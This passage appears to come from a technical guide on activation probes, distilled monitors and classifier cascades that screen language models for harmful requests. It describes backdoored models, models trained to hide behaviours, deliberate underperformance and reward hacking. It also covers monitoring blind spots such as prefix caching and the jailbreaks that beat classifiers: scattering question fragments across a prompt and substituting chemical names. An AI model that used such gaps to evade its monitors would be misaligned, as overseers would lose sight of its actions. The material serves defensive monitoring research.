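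Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe only detects keywords, because it also breaks the link between words and labels. A probe that reads only vocabulary falls to 0.5, just as a better probe would. For probes that classify single words, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) solves this by giving each word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word appears. A probe that relied only on the word's identity would fit these labels as well as the real ones. For whole prompts, the text-only classifier serves a similar purpose.

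An engineer can also look for shortcuts before training. The software behind *Have I Seen Enough?* calculates how well each irrelevant but visible variable predicts the label, and does not build the dataset if any variable's predictive strength exceeds a limit. For harmful requests, such variables might include prompt length or whether the prompt contains a question mark.

### Reading an adapter's weights

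Although an adapter's individual numbers have no fixed meaning, the product BA does not depend on how the adapter is factored. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) used this product to identify adapters' training objectives without running the model. The 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B included ordinary fine-tunes and adapters trained by DPO to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. For each changed matrix, Paul measured the size of the change, how many directions it was spread over, and how closely those directions matched an average healthy adapter. A classifier using these measurements separated every pair of groups with an AUROC of 1.00.

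Most of these comparisons also mix different training methods. Only the comparison between harmful and unhelpful preferences uses a single method, and its test set had five adapters. If they were split three and two, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. A stronger result is that the main axis of variation among all the DPO adapters, found without using the labels, separated the two objectives perfectly. But these adapters shared a random seed and differed mainly in training length, so they are closer to snapshots of two training runs than to independent examples.

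The classifier failed on adapters made by another method, which inserts a direction from activation space into the weights. It rated them all healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. These adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so the failure may not apply to adapters that work. For a distilled monitor, this kind of analysis might help confirm that a supplier used the declared training method and objective, but it would not show that the monitor's verdicts are right.

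*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could identify a backdoor from a summary of the weight change. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, the backdoor made Gemma 3 270M write code that contacted the wrong server. A script produced a one-page list of the tokens that the weight change affected most, and the language model judged whether anything on the list was suspicious.

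When inspecting weights, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models when training had changed all the weights of the transformer layers, and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Comparing outputs with a trusted reference worked far better for adapters. Bulut ran the original and adapted models on six example tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely, and the reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 from these lists.

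### Asking the model what it learned

An auditor can also ask a fine-tuned model to describe its own training, though models are often unreliable at this. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an extra adapter to improve the answers. They first built hundreds of fine-tuned versions of one base model M, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. If Δ_i is the change that produces behaviour i, a single introspection adapter A is trained across all the versions to minimise

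−log p(correct description of behaviour i | question, M + Δ_i + A)

A round of DPO then teaches it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI agent with access to the introspection adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. When Shenoy and colleagues questioned the models directly, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. Another model had learned 52 ways to exploit a flawed reward system. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them but never the goal behind them.

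The adapter also reports behaviours that a model does not have. On two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of its reports described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models without that behaviour. A model that deliberately underperforms is therefore about 2.1 times as likely to receive such a report as one that does not. If an auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that a model was underperforming deliberately, one such report would raise that to only 19%. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false reports are common, especially when the adapter is applied to the original model.

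Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 questions five times, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The success rate was 100% for a model that inserted French phrases into English answers and 0% for one that switched entirely to French. Across the eight models, 59% of all answers described invented behaviours, and for two models at least 99% did. When only the LoRA settings used to train the French-phrase model were changed, the adapter's success rate on it fell from near 100% to almost zero.

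Both follow-up approaches reduce the problem without solving it. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a new reporting adapter for each model from that model's own fine-tuning data, which raised the average success rate from 39% to 66% and cut invented reports to 29%. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *WaXup* that an ordinary introspection adapter quickly memorised its training models. Adding averages of pairs of those models to the training set raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

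None of these studies examined an adapter trained on a probe's scores. An operator could prompt such a student to describe what makes it raise a flag, but should treat the answer as a hypothesis. If the answer is weapons, for example, the operator can test the student on harmless texts about weapons.

### One disputed flag

Suppose a company blocks the request "How can I kill a Python process" and the user complains. The company runs a linear probe that flags a request when its average token score is above 0. It also has an adapter distilled from the probe, which flags a request when its output probability is above 0.5. An auditor replaces "kill" with "stop" and runs both monitors again. For simplicity, each word is one token.

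| | How | can | I | kill / stop | a | Python | process | Probe's average | Probe's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| "stop" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The probe's token scores pointed to "kill" before the auditor changed anything. Replacing the word confirms this and shows that the raised score on "a" came from the word before it. The student gives only one number, so the auditor might have to try several replacements to find the word responsible. Once the auditor finds it, the evidence is equally good for both monitors.

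| What the auditor wants to establish | Probe | Student |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded score is right | Recalculate it from the saved activation | Rerun the model and adapter on the full conversation |
| "kill" caused the flag | Token scores, then a replacement | Replacements |
| The monitor often confuses alarming words with harm | Test matched harmful and harmless prompts | The same test |
| The signal affects the model's answer | Remove the direction and rerun the model | No single direction to remove |
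| The error came from a particular stage | Check the probe's labels and training examples | Check these, the teacher score and the student's training |

For the last row, the auditor needs the original probe to tell where the student's mistake came from. The probe gave the request 0.62, so the student probably inherited the mistake, and retraining it on the same scores would not help. If the probe had given the request 0.38, the mistake would have come from distillation or a later change, and the engineer could leave the probe's labels unchanged.

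### Logging disagreement with the original probe

An operator who switches to a student can keep the probe as a reference by saving its weights, threshold and layer, along with the model version it was trained on. The operator then runs the probe on a random sample of traffic and logs its score alongside the student's. Merging the student's adapter into the model can make the probe less accurate, so in that case the operator needs to replay the sample through the old model.

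Suppose the two monitors gave different verdicts on 3% of requests at launch. In a sample of 1,000 requests, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

A later rate of 5% would therefore be hard to explain by chance. It would show that the traffic or one of the monitors had changed, but not which monitor was right, so people would have to label some of the disputed cases. They should also label some cases where the monitors agree, because a student that has inherited its probe's reliance on alarming words will make the same mistakes as the probe, and the log will record no disagreement.

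## Running live probes in production, alone and with other classifiers

An operator who keeps the original probe only as a reference can run it on a sample of traffic at any convenient speed, but a live probe that guards a service has to score every token of every conversation while the user waits. The hard part is getting the activations to the probe, since the scoring itself takes little computation. A linear probe that reads L layers of d numbers each takes about 2Ld operations per token, or 377,000 for 46 layers of 4,096 numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with about 8 billion operations per token for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

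### Reading activations from an inference engine

Companies usually serve language models through an inference engine, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that processes many users' requests together on a group of GPUs. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the optimisations that make these engines fast also make activations harder to read. The engine joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so the software has to track which conversation each activation belongs to. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one prompt arrive in several batches. A very large model runs across several GPUs, each of which holds only part of a layer's result until they merge the parts. Goodfire read the activations just after a merge, when the complete vector was available.

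CUDA graphs cause a further problem. To save time, the engine records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it for each new token. An ordinary hook, which is code that runs whenever a layer finishes, does not run during a replay. Goodfire could do without the graphs because it was collecting activations from finished texts, where they save little time, but a live probe also has to read tokens as the model generates them.

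In *ProbeX*, one engineer's public test of probes on three open models, turning the graphs off so that an ordinary hook could run increased the time per generated token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang with a single user connected. This slowdown is largest when few users are connected, so a busy service would lose less. The engineer then wrote a custom operation that becomes part of the recorded graph and copies the activation to a fixed place in memory. This added about 0% to the time per token, and the activations matched those from a standard offline library almost exactly. Anyone can recompute the headline figures from the saved results, but checking the measurements requires GPUs.

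Goodfire's recorded activations took up about 33 terabytes for 3 billion tokens, or 11 kilobytes per token. A live probe needs almost none of this storage because it can score an activation on the GPU and discard it. It only has to keep a small running state for each conversation. For a probe that averages its token scores, the state is a total and a count. The Iris probe keeps the 128 numbers of its running summary. Anthropic's probe keeps one number, an exponential moving average of its scores:

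m_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·m_{t−1}

Suppose α is 0.5, the average is −2 and the threshold is 5. One stray token scoring 8 raises the average to 3, still below the threshold. A second token at 8 raises it to 5.5, and the probe flags the conversation.

### What monitoring costs in practice

Alfano and colleagues measured the overhead of Iris on a working server. They ran the Beam model on four GPUs, with 1 to 64 users at a time, and held back each generated token until its score had arrived. Without this delay, a user could see harmful text before the probe had scored it.

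| 64 concurrent users | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of throughput | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time to complete a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The 0.6% loss doesn't account for the extra GPU. Five GPUs produced 99.4% of the output that four had produced, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. An operator short of GPUs would do better to share one, although sharing raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

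These overheads are far higher than the added arithmetic can explain. Iris takes about 690,000 operations per token. Beam uses about 23 billion parameters per token, or about 46 billion operations, so the probe adds less than 0.002%. Most of the overhead must come from moving data, scheduling and waiting for scores. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running the Gemini probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model classifier, but that figure doesn't measure the slowdown users experience either.

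A live probe still costs much less to run than a second model of any size. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of inference. A text student of that size would cost about the same to run. A probe can also score each token as the model produces it, while a separate classifier checking the response in real time lags by at least one forward pass.

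### Tokens that the engine does not recompute

Many requests begin with text that the engine has already processed, such as a long system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation. With prefix caching, the engine saves and reuses that text's keys and values, the vectors that attention reads from earlier positions. It does not save the activations that a probe reads, so the probe has nothing to score for the cached tokens.

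In a *ProbeX* test where many prompts shared beginnings, monitors that read tokens throughout the prompt were 94.4% blind. Some of these gaps are harmless, because an operator has little reason to monitor its own system prompt, but others are not. If an attacker sends the same long prompt twice, the engine may compute activations only for its last token the second time. A probe that averages over the activations it receives would then score the whole prompt on that token alone.

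One remedy is to read only the last token, which the engine always recomputes. *ProbeX* found that this token's activation was practically the same with and without caching. But the probe has to be trained for that position, and it gives no score for earlier parts of the prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information and had the probe read the question's last token, which should also work with caching. This adds computation, about 3% of the main model's by their rough estimate, and delays the response slightly.

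Another remedy is to make the engine process every prompt in full, without using the cache. In the *ProbeX* test, this cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. If 94.4% of the prompt tokens had come from the cache, the engine had to process about 18 times as many prompt tokens as before. Throughput presumably fell by a much smaller factor because the engine also spends time generating responses, which this change does not affect.

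The most efficient general solution is to save the probe's running state along with the cached text, so the probe can resume from that state when a new request reuses the text. Alfano and colleagues ran their benchmark with prefix caching on and allowed up to 64 gigabytes for stored probe state. A single Iris state takes about half a kilobyte, while saving the activations would take about 10 kilobytes per token, or a gigabyte for a prefix of 100,000 tokens. But a saved state is valid only for the probe that produced it, so installing a new probe requires clearing the cache or reprocessing the text.

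Students largely avoid this problem. A text classifier reads the tokens, which the operator always has. An adapter that answers a question at the end of the conversation, like those of Oldfield and colleagues, can read the cached keys and values as the main model does.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past it because neither the prompt nor the response looked dangerous on its own. Attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through a long prompt and had the model reassemble them, or told the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words.

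The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. It found more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. The table compares the four systems, with the first system's compute set at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the attackers' eight target questions.

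| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe is linear and reads the activations of every layer of the model it protects, joined into one vector. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe on all the layers let through about 1.4% of recorded attacks, and probes on fewer layers let through more. The probe can classify the whole exchange without extra processing because the activations for a response also reflect the prompt.

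Each training conversation had a single label, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss would push that paragraph's score towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most of the weight in the loss to the highest averages, a method that Alfano and colleagues later adapted for Iris. The opening paragraph can then keep a low score in both conversations. More attacks got through without these two changes.

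In production, the probe scores all traffic. If its score stays below a threshold, the exchange continues. Otherwise, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 · probe's score + 0.45 · classifier's score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, for example, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a system with a threshold of 0 would let the exchange through. The probe can clear an exchange alone, but blocking one also requires the classifier, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch nearly all attacks without causing many refusals. In a month of tests on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier.

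That percentage explains most of the saving. The cost of a two-stage system is

C = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic passed on. In the earlier system, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on 10%, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's cost. With a probe that costs almost nothing, the total is 0.055, about an eighth as much. Replacing the probe with a text student the size of that small classifier would bring the total back to about 0.39, even if the student passed on no more traffic than the probe did.

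The other improvements are less certain. The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original system, but the two-stage system without a probe has an even lower rate in the table. The low vulnerability rate is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the rates of all three other systems. The evidence is therefore strong that the probe greatly reduced the compute needed for monitoring, but weaker that it made the system harder to break.

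### The Gemini cascade

Google DeepMind's design lets the probe decide in both directions. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for a probe that reads the user's prompt:

- if the score is at or below τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless;
- if it is at or above τ₂, the system treats the prompt as an attack;
- if it lies between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.

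Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to Flash. They can be at different distances from the probe's usual threshold, which is useful because the researchers' error measure penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

On that measure, the probe alone had an error of 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. A cascade that passed on 8% of prompts did better than either. Taking the cost of one Flash call as 1 and the probe's as 0.0001, the average cost per prompt is

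0.0001 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.0801

or about a twelfth of the cost of using Flash for everything. A service with a million prompts would make 80,000 calls to Flash. The paper also mentions a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. By the same formula, that would correspond to passing on about 2% of prompts. The probe itself accounts for almost none of the cost in either case, so making it cheaper would save nothing worth having.

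The gain in accuracy is uncertain. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers drew the curve of cost against error by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it is. Still, on that curve, sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, so the probe must have been right on some prompts that Flash would have got wrong, including some on which the probe was fairly confident.

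OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

In any cascade, an attacker can bypass the second stage by finding a prompt that the first stage confidently rates harmless. Averages on a fixed test set can hide this weakness. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a large advantage for this reason, though they had not tested their own cascades against people trying to beat them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* included such testing, with an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system.

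### Independent errors

A second monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how their monitors ranked about 7,000 recorded attack attempts. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than two external text classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two text classifiers, although the second pair takes more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which somewhat inflates every pair's results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

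A simple model shows how much independence can matter. Suppose each of two monitors, used alone, misses 10% of attacks when its threshold flags 0.1% of harmless traffic. Their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging the two scores leaves the distance between harmful and harmless cases unchanged but multiplies the spread by

√((1 + ρ)/2)

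The operator then resets the threshold so that the average also flags 0.1% of harmless traffic.

| Correlation between errors | Attacks missed by the average |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

The second monitor adds little when its correlation with the first is 0.9, but it prevents three quarters of the misses when the correlation is 0.5, even though neither monitor is any better on its own.

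Distillation could therefore do harm that comparing the student with its probe would not reveal. Suppose a text student is exactly as accurate as the probe, but the correlation between its errors and the second classifier's is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the probe. In this example, the pair would miss 8% of attacks instead of 2.5%. A rise in correlation is plausible because both monitors would now read the same text, and a disguise that gets past one text classifier may well get past another. This is an inference, since neither the Anthropic nor the Gemini study tested a distilled student in place of the probe.

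The size of the effect would depend on why the probe's errors were different. The probe read activations, drew on a larger model than either text classifier did, and was linear. If the larger model was the main reason, a text student built from an unrelated model might preserve much of the independence. An adapter on the monitored model would keep both the activations and the larger model, so it is probably a safer replacement than a text classifier.

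The training of Anthropic's probe also provides some evidence against the worry. The probe was trained on graded scores from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, though hard labels from the original data worked about as well. It still made fairly different errors. A text classifier trained on a probe's scores might likewise make some errors of its own, but the second stage is more likely to share them because they would be a text classifier's errors.

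Before replacing a probe with a student model distilled from it, an engineer can run the probe, the student and the second classifier on the same attacks and harmless requests. The engineer can then compare the probe plus the classifier with the student plus the classifier, at the same false positive rate. If the pair with the student misses more attacks, the student is a poor replacement in that system, however closely its scores match the probe's.

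### When a separate classifier is the better choice

An operator has to use a text classifier if the model is closed or the host's software returns only tokens. A single text classifier is also easier to manage when several models share one filter, because each model would need its own probe, threshold and maintenance. If the rules change often, an operator can rewrite a language model's instructions in minutes, whereas a probe or a distilled student needs new training data. Iris, for instance, enforces one fixed policy on one model.

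Even with full access, a language model that reads the text is a sensible default for most classification, because it needs no labelled examples and handles unfamiliar inputs better than a probe does. The clearest reason to prefer a probe is that it saves compute when it reads a model that is already running. If the operator has to run a model just to get activations, as Rakuten did to find personal data, the probe takes at least as much compute as that model's forward pass.

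A probe is also worth considering when the operator can't trust what the model writes. A model that is deceiving its user, or behaving well because it has recognised a test, may show no sign of it in its text. The backdoor that MacDiarmid and colleagues detected is an example. Distilling the probe into a student that reports its verdict in text loses part of this benefit, because the operator again has to trust the model's output.

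In other cases, a probe is better than a prompted model but not necessarily better than a trained student. Prompting may fail to draw out information that a model encodes, as in the code-security tests, or the model's stated confidence may be unreliable. The probe's training examples then show what the operator wants more precisely than a prompt can, and a student trained on the probe's scores, like Cacioli's, receives the same guidance. An operator who needs a probe only for these reasons can reasonably distil it, while one who relies on its low compute requirements or its independence from the text has more reason to keep it running.
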